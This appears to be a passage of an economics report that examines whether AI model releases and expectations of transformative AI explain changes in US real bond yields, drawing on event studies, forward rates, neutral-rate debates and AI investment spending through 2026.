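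Splitting the releases by whether they pushed forecasts back weakens the test further. Around the thirteen that did, TIPS yields barely moved, but the gap between Treasury and TIPS yields, a common measure of expected inflation, narrowed at every maturity. Around the other seventeen, the gap narrowed only at longer maturities, and the change was marginally significant only at the longest. Some of the evidence against the extinction explanation therefore comes from releases with hardly any fall in real yields to explain.

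Andrews and Farboodi's other method is a simple model that treats the whole economy as a single household. It uses forward rates, the rates that today's bond prices imply for lending between two future dates. They looked at loans that start in ten years and end between one and ten years after that. In their model, a change in expected growth or in the chance of an extreme outcome moves all these rates by the same amount. A change in uncertainty about growth moves the rates on the longest loans most, because an error in the growth rate compounds over time.

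The rates for all these loans fell by nearly the same amount. The average release lowered them by about 0.098 percentage points compared with ordinary dates, which is at the 1.3rd percentile of the random sets. The tilt towards longer loans was unremarkable, at the 38th percentile. Precautionary saving against uncertain AI growth therefore seems to explain little of the fall.

Under the basic rule, r = ρ + δ + θg, investors could have lowered their estimate of δ, which here includes the chance of abundance, by 0.098 points. If θ = 2, they could instead have lowered their estimate of yearly growth by 0.049 points. Any combination of reductions in δ and θg that adds up to 0.098 points would also fit.

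These numbers become implausible when added up over thirty releases. They imply that investors cut either their forecast of yearly growth by 1.47 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. The cut to growth would remove most of the 2% growth in the ordinary case. The cut to the chance of an extreme outcome requires investors to have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, which amounts to a 59% chance of extinction or abundance within thirty years. The thirty-year real rate at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%, so impatience, growth and everything else would have had to contribute about −1.3 points.

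Andrews and Farboodi doubt the model for this reason and because it assumes that people can insure against every risk and that AI's effect on growth is unrelated to the chance of an extreme outcome. A more powerful AI might well raise both. They prefer to leave open the explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without lowering expected growth, such as bondholders not benefiting from the boom or government debt becoming safer.

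### Default insurance, corporate bonds and shares

The price of insurance against a US default gives some evidence on the safer-debt explanation, which predicts that this price should fall. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of five-year insurance mostly moved as it does around random dates, though there were some significant changes early in the window around releases that brought forecasts forward. Five-year insurance can't show whether the risk of default twenty years from now changed, but five-year Treasury yields also fell, and safer debt should have lowered both those yields and the price of the insurance.

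Corporate bond yields fell along with Treasury yields around the same seventeen releases. The gap between the two should have widened if only the government had become safer. It narrowed slightly around these releases, though not significantly, and widened significantly around the other thirteen. The narrowing fits better with investors valuing safe payments more in general than with the government alone becoming safer, although changes in the companies' bankruptcy risk could have hidden a change in the government's default risk.

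Share prices are harder to explain. The S&P 500 index and the shares of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, mostly moved as they do around random dates. Nvidia's price swings so much that a modest reaction could be hard to detect, and investors may have already expected good models. Still, it is strange for news about AI to measurably move thirty-year government bonds but not Nvidia's shares. The result also fits poorly with Caballero's explanation, in which yields fall because AI makes the owners of capital richer. If their wealth had jumped around these releases, share prices should have risen.

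### Closed models and open models

All the main models in the thirty-date sample are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. Other companies publish the numerical weights that make up a model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Björkegren added these open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. His sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases from late 2022 to August 2025.

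Yields fell around releases of closed models, as in the original study, but rose around releases of open ones. The table shows his estimates, in basis points, of the change in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after.

| Bond | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year Treasury | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| Thirty-year TIPS | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

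Treasury yields fell around closed releases (p ≤ 0.01) and rose around open ones (p = 0.04 to 0.08). The evidence from TIPS is weaker, with p-values of up to 0.16 for closed releases and 0.19 for open ones. In every case, the evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than for a change in either. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

This makes the original finding less extreme but more puzzling. He calculated that the closed-model releases of 2023 and 2024 would together have lowered long-term yields by about 1.5 percentage points, while the pooled releases would have changed them very little. But closed and open models use much the same technology, so a belief that powerful AI is coming sooner can't easily explain why yields would fall after closed releases and rise after open ones.

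Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more firms to borrow and invest in AI, which would raise rates, while the gains from closed models go to a few large companies with plenty of cash. It's also possible that companies release the two kinds of model at systematically different times for reasons unrelated to AI. He found that neither the models' quality nor their country of origin consistently explained the pattern.

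He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and releases that pushed it back. This conflicts with the most convincing result in the newer study. The samples differ, since nearly half of his releases are open models. Among closed models alone, his estimates show a larger fall in yields when the forecast moved closer, but he calls them extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added fourteen releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their thirty, yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, though the result was less statistically significant.

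Overlapping windows are a particular problem when comparing open and closed models. DeepSeek released V2, an open model, on 6 May 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-4o, a closed one, a week later. The two windows share 26 of their 31 trading days, so the regression has to divide the same yield movements between the two releases. If it overestimates the fall around closed releases, it will tend to overestimate the rise around open ones. Björkegren found the same opposite movements, of roughly ten basis points each, when he simply took the median change in each group, so the overlap doesn't fully explain the difference. But the median rise around open releases mostly stayed within the range that 90% of random dates produced.

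### What changed between versions

The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reported that bond yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points around 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. It included DeepSeek and stopped at the end of 2024, before the US tariff announcements and other policy changes of 2025. More than half of the release dates in the July 2026 version are from 2025.

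The estimate from the simple model also changed, from 0.132 points per release in July 2025 to 0.208 in September 2025 and 0.098 in July 2026. Andrews and Farboodi explained in the September version that they had mistakenly used a longer sample for the first figure. The later change reflects different releases, bonds and methods. All three figures have the same sign, but their spread suggests that the exact size is unreliable.

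The newer list also changes some of the release dates. It moves Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024 and Gemini 2.0 from 11 December 2024 to 30 January 2025, and it replaces o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, with a preview version from September. Each change is large enough that the old and new 15-day windows don't overlap. There are reasonable arguments for either date, since companies often announce a model, let some customers try it and open it to everyone later. But with so few events, these choices can affect the result.

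The choice of forecast matters in the same way. In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi found that releases brought forward the predicted date of "weakly general" AI, which has easier requirements. They later used the forecast for the more demanding milestone to separate good news from bad, but that forecast showed no clear change around the same releases.

The September version also contains a result that counts against the whole idea. Andrews and Farboodi measured the size of yield changes around releases, ignoring direction, and found that they were no larger than usual. If releases gave investors unusually important news, yields should have moved further than on ordinary dates, up after some releases and down after others. Instead, the changes were of ordinary size but were downward unusually often, which they wrote was the opposite of what they had expected. Small pieces of news that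 all pushed yields down could produce this pattern, but so could releases that happened to fall in weeks when yields were declining for other reasons.

### Clustered releases and other news

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. A banking scare makes investors buy government bonds, so yields could have fallen around that date even if neither company had released anything. To check whether such coincidences explained the result, Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis without each possible set of one, two or three releases. Yields still fell around the remaining releases that had brought forecasts forward, but the fall was no longer statistically significant when certain pairs or trios were left out.

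They also controlled for surprises in economic data, expected stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, and the fall remained significant at longer maturities. It remained so when they replaced the random dates with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions or the publication dates of major economic statistics. These checks make it unlikely that some regular event around the same time as the model releases caused the fall. They are less able to rule out irregular events such as tariff announcements, which the three controls capture only in part.

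A more serious problem is that releases cluster. Five of the thirty dates fall between 30 January and 27 February 2025. If yields fell during those weeks for any reason, the fall would appear in five windows, and much of it would show up in the regression as an effect of AI. Random dates rarely bunch so tightly, so the permutation test compares the real dates with sets that are less exposed to yield movements in a single month. Its p-values are therefore probably too low.

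The time-shift test keeps the clusters intact and gives higher p-values, perhaps partly because dropping eight dates leaves less evidence. But for the seventeen releases that brought forecasts forward, the p-value over 15 days is still 0.030, even without the later ones. That result is the best reason to think the fall in yields is real. It also counts against the prediction that good news about AI raises yields, since a rise of similar size should have been about as easy to detect.

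Models released since December 2025 offer a fairer test. Researchers could choose the list of companies, the definition of a release date, the time window and the Metaculus question before looking at yields, and then check whether yields fell again.

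## What long-term real rates have done since 2023, and why

Bond yields rose over the period as a whole, though they may have dipped around releases of new AI models. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone lending to the US government for thirty years could earn about 1.6% a year after inflation. By August 2026, a new lender could earn almost 3%. Chow and colleagues would expect a rise like this if investors have begun to take transformative AI seriously. But tighter monetary policy, government deficits or the rush to build data centres could also have caused it. The timing of the rise, and the maturities at which it was largest, help to separate these causes.

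### How far real yields have risen

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes official yields in a database called FRED. The table's thirty-year TIPS yields are monthly averages from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), plus one daily yield from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The ten-year averages come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025), except the October 2026 average, which comes from the same series (2026).

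The yearly averages for twenty-year TIPS come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and the latest month's figure comes from ALFRED's series of the same name (2026). The yields at the start of 2026 come from two market-data summaries, *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) and *20Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026).

| Date | Ten-year | Twenty-year | Thirty-year |
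|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 1.52% | 0.64% (2022 average) | 1.60% |
| January 2023 | 1.29% | 1.73% (2023 average) | 1.42% |
| December 2024 | 2.09% | 2.06% (2024 average) | 2.31% |
| End of 2025 | 1.94% (start of 2026) | 2.39% (start of 2026) | 2.58% (December) |
| Latest | 2.78% (October 2026) | 2.92% (September 2026) | 2.96% (4 August 2026) |

The thirty-year yield rose in two bursts. It climbed from 1.42% in January 2023 to 2.48% that October, then gained only a tenth of a percentage point over the next 26 months, while AI models improved enormously. The second burst came in 2026 and is clearest in the ten-year yield, which rose from a low of 1.72% on 27 February to an average of 2.78% in October.

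Since 2003, the ten-year real yield has had a higher monthly average only once, at 2.89% in November 2008. Investors were not expecting a boom during that financial crisis, so a high real yield does not necessarily reflect optimism about growth.

### How much of the rise AI could explain

The formula for weak signals, −ln(1 − p) / 30, converts p, the chance that a bond's payment will be worthless, into a rise in the bond's yield. The table compares the calculated rises with the actual rise in the thirty-year yield, 1.36 points between November 2022 and 4 August 2026.

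| Chance of transformative AI within thirty years | Predicted rise (points) | Compared with the actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 26% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 55% |
| 50% | 2.31 | 170% |

If expectations of transformative AI caused the whole rise in long-term real yields, and investors had previously ignored the possibility, they would now give it a chance of about 34%. If they already gave it a 10% chance in November 2022, the same rise would take their estimate to about 40%. A jump from zero to 50% looks unlikely, because something else would have had to lower yields by almost a percentage point at the same time.

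The rise in long-term real rates is therefore large enough that it could partly reflect a substantial change in expectations about AI. How much of the rise AI explains depends on how much the other causes contributed.

### Central banks, deficits and the term premium

Most of the increase in long-term real rates since the pandemic came in the year before ChatGPT's release, while the Federal Reserve was raising its policy rate to fight inflation. Halperin attributes the increase to monetary policy, and that explanation fits that year well.

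Changes in the Federal Reserve's policy rate explain long-term real yields less well after October 2023. That month, the policy rate was above 5% and the thirty-year real yield averaged 2.48%. By early August 2026, the policy rate had fallen to 3.63%, but the real yield had risen to 2.96%.

Monetary policy should also matter least for lending in the distant future. The yields on ten-year and thirty-year bonds together imply a rate for a loan that starts in ten years and lasts for twenty:

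forward rate = [(1 + y₃₀)^30 / (1 + y₁₀)^10]^(1/20) − 1

Here y₁₀ and y₃₀ are the ten-year and thirty-year TIPS yields. The resulting forward rate is approximate because TIPS pay interest before they mature. It was about 1.6% in November 2022 and about 3.2% on 4 August 2026, when the ten-year yield was 2.40%. It is hard to see why fighting inflation in the 2020s would double the real cost of borrowing between 2036 and 2056, although long-term yields do sometimes overreact to central banks.

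Investors would demand a higher rate on such loans if they expected an AI boom in the 2040s, or if they expected the government to keep running large deficits. Wachter and Wachter put US government debt at close to 120% of GDP, and the Treasury must offer yields high enough to attract buyers. But debt alone is a poor predictor of real yields. It grew throughout the 2010s, while the thirty-year real yield fell from 2.16% in February 2010 to 0.52% in December 2019. The Federal Reserve was buying bonds on a large scale for part of that time, which would have hidden some of the debt's effect on yields.

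The term premium could also have risen. Investors in ordinary bonds want compensation for inflation risk, but there is little sign that they are worried about inflation. On 4 August the Federal Reserve listed the ordinary thirty-year yield at 5.18%, only 2.22 points above the yield on TIPS. But inflation-linked bonds have a term premium too, because an owner who sells early doesn't know what real yields will be by then. If investors now want an extra half a point for that risk, it would explain over a third of the rise since ChatGPT's release, for reasons unrelated to growth. Nobody can observe the premium directly, and economists' models give different estimates of its size.

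### Borrowing to build data centres

Spending by the five large technology companies in Wachter and Wachter's study is set to double in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, although none of the companies has published formal guidance for that year. That would equal 19% of US private fixed investment, compared with 3% in 2022, though the comparison is rough because the companies' figures include spending abroad. The 2026 forecast is 2.4% of GDP, well above the peak of about 1.5% that telecommunications investment reached in the late 1990s.

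Spending on this scale can raise interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth. Suppose the five companies want to invest $600 billion a year more than they did in 2022. The economy can't produce the extra buildings and machines at once, so other people must consume less or other companies must invest less. If households save $300 billion more and other companies cancel $300 billion of projects for each percentage point the real rate rises, the rate has to rise by one point. If foreign lenders would also supply $600 billion for each point, it has to rise by only half a point.

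This can happen even if the companies don't borrow, because buying servers with their own profits leaves them less cash to lend to others or return to shareholders. It can also happen even if they don't expect the economy to boom. A company that expects a data centre to win $20 billion of business from its rivals has a good reason to build it, although the country may be little richer as a result.

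The timing fits this explanation best in 2026. AI spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, when real yields rose fastest. Spending grew by a factor of 2.5 between 2023 and 2025, but the ten-year real yield rose only from 1.84% in December 2023 to 1.94% at the start of 2026. The yield then rose 0.84 percentage points by October 2026, in a year when spending was expected to increase by $374 billion.

A building boom that ends within a few years should raise shorter yields most. If it added one percentage point to short-term real rates for five years, it would add half a point to the ten-year yield and a quarter of a point to the twenty-year yield. From the start of 2026 to September, the ten-year yield rose by 0.70 points and the twenty-year yield by 0.53. The ten-year yield did rise more, but the difference is smaller than this example predicts, so investors may expect the building to last longer,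 or something else may also have raised yields. Expectations of tighter monetary policy could produce a similar pattern.

### The dispute over the neutral rate

Central banks need to know whether AI has raised the neutral rate, the real short-term rate that neither speeds nor slows the economy. Economists call it r* and have to estimate it because they can't observe it. If people expect inflation of 2%, a policy rate of 3.63% is a real rate of about 1.6%. That would restrain the economy if the neutral rate were 1%, but stimulate it if AI had raised the neutral rate to 2%. A central bank that missed the change could let inflation rise while believing that its policy was tight.

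Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve argued for a higher neutral rate in a February 2026 speech, and PIMCO reports that a growing share of central bankers agree with him. PIMCO says some observers also point to the late 1990s, when faster productivity growth coincided with rising estimates of the neutral rate.

PIMCO disagrees, citing the forward rate for five-year loans that start in five years. It considers this a useful proxy for the neutral rate because temporary economic conditions should have passed by then. From January 2023, the real version of this rate rose by roughly 100 basis points. But it fell by a total of about 100 basis points on the 43 days when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important model, so it must have risen by about 200 on all other days combined.

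This is hard to dismiss as luck. If the forward rate typically moves five or six basis points a day, 43 random days would usually produce a net move of 33 to 39 basis points in either direction. But the calculation ignores any reversal on the days after a release. PIMCO also describes Andrews and Farboodi's results as similar, but in those results yields began to fall two or three weeks before the releases.

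The choice of days also leaves out most news about investment, because technology companies announce their spending plans when they report their profits, and seldom on the day they release a model. If those plans raised the neutral rate, the effect would appear on PIMCO's other days, when the forward rate rose.

PIMCO's measure includes a term premium, which is not part of the neutral rate. Using a model by Federal Reserve staff, the firm estimates that a lower premium explains about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases. Only the other half is evidence that investors expect lower short-term rates. For the same reason, the overall rise in yields does not prove that the neutral rate has gone up.

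PIMCO argues that computers in the 1990s made workers more productive and raised incomes widely, whereas share prices now suggest that a smaller group of owners will receive most of the gains from AI. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which would lower the neutral rate. Even if PIMCO is right about households, central bankers who stress investment could still be right about the next few years, when companies are building data centres.

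### What AI investment implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter inferred from the companies' spending how productive managers must expect AI to be, assuming that the companies will at least break even. In their model, the amount of AI capital worth owning is proportional to the AI sector's productivity, so if productivity is multiplied by m, companies want m times as many data centres and servers.

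They assumed that a quarter of this capital wears out each year. If the $155 billion that companies spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, they must have owned about $620 billion of it. Between 2024 and 2027 they have to replace what they had, build the additional capital and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of three more years:

total spending = $620 billion × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m]

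Actual and forecast spending over the four years adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives m = 2.7. About three-quarters of that total is forecast spending for 2026 and 2027. If the companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, m would be 2.4.

The large leap in productivity occurs in the AI sector, which produced only about 3% of output beforehand. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this leap alone would make GDP 5.4% higher by 2030. They then assume a 50% chance of another leap of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030, which gives three scenarios.

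| Scenario | Further leaps by 2030 | Chance | GDP added by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Even the scenario that Wachter and Wachter call a singularity adds only about 6.8% a year when compounded over seven years, far below the 30% in Chow and colleagues' definition of transformative AI. Wachter and Wachter contrast their moderate scenario with a less optimistic estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Based on the tasks that AI can do, he estimates that it will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

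The range widens further after 2030, when the yearly chance of a leap drops to 4%. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, but the middle 80% of simulations range from 5% to 58%. In the singularity scenario, the average is 231% and the range is 58% to 440%.

The paper's best-known figure, long-run growth of about 7% a year, comes from share prices and not from the companies' spending. Wachter and Wachter used a standard formula in which expected dividend growth is the return investors require minus the dividend yield. For the required return, they added an equity premium of 5% to the thirty-year TIPS yield:

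2.7% + 5% − 1.06% = 6.6%

They rounded this to 7% and chose the 4% chance of further leaps to match it. An equity premium of 3% would have given 4.6%. Because the calculation starts from the bond yield, the 7% can't be independent evidence that bond investors have underestimated growth. It is also a growth rate for the AI sector, and the whole economy would approach that rate only when AI produced nearly everything.

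Managers could be wrong about the first leap as well. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment might be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, or a race in which each company builds for customers that only one of them can win. When they repeated the calculation assuming that each company expected to be the only survivor, the implied leap ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The range reflects how much the companies' plans differ, but it isn't evidence of whether customers will pay for what they build.

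### Why investment and bonds seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears because the companies need only the first leap to break even on their investment through 2027. With a risk aversion coefficient of 1, an extra 5.4% of GDP by 2030 should raise the ten-year real yield by about 0.5 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by less than 0.2. Either increase could easily be part of the rise since 2022.

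The further leaps should be easier to see in yields. If investors accepted the odds in the table, they would value a payment due after 2030 about 14% less than in the moderate scenario. That would add another 1.5 percentage points to the ten-year yield and 0.5 points to the thirty-year yield. Instead, the ten-year yield rose by 0.88 points between November 2022 and 4 August 2026, less than the thirty-year yield. Bond investors do not seem to expect a boom of this size by 2030, unless something else held down the ten-year yield.

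But the companies may not expect it either. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% odds to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than inferring them from spending. Some executives do talk as though more leaps are coming. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would take about three leaps beyond the first, but the investment through 2027 is consistent with much less.

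The companies and the bondholders also need to be right about different periods. If servers last about four years, a company that buys them in 2027 is betting on demand until the early 2030s, while the value of a thirty-year bond depends on how rich people will be in the 2050s.

Uncertainty makes the long-run effect on yields smaller still. With the paper's risk aversion of 3, the safe rate after 2030 is higher than without AI by about 0.2 percentage points in the moderate scenario, 0.4 in the transformative one and 0.55 in the singularity. Wachter and Wachter add that faster growth would make government debt safer, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise. In the moderate scenario, Treasury yields could then stay the same or fall slightly.

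### Yields during the AI scares of 2026

In February 2026 Citrini published an essay, written as a memo from June 2028, in which companies had replaced office workers with AI and consumer spending had collapsed. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, said that share prices allegedly fell in response. The ten-year real yield also fell, from 1.94% at the beginning of February to 1.72% on 27 February, but had risen to 2.00% by the end of March. Precautionary saving would explain why the yield fell, but a month's movement isn't enough to show that the essay caused it.

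The ten-year real yield averaged 2.40% in August, 2.64% in September and 2.78% in October, according to FRED. In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought warnings of extinction to a wider public. Fear of extinction should raise yields, but the yield had already been rising every month since June. Even if the warnings had caused the whole increase between August and September, it would imply that the chance of extinction within ten years had risen by only 2.4 percentage points.

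Daily yields would be better for studying the effect of a single accident or a pause in training, but they are noisy. On 31 July 2026 the thirty-year real yield rose from 2.98% to 3.03%, and two trading days later it was 2.96%. If new fears of extinction had caused that one-day rise, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance that humanity dies out within thirty years by about 1.5 percentage points. Daily moves of this size are ordinary, so a change that large in investors' beliefs could go unnoticed.
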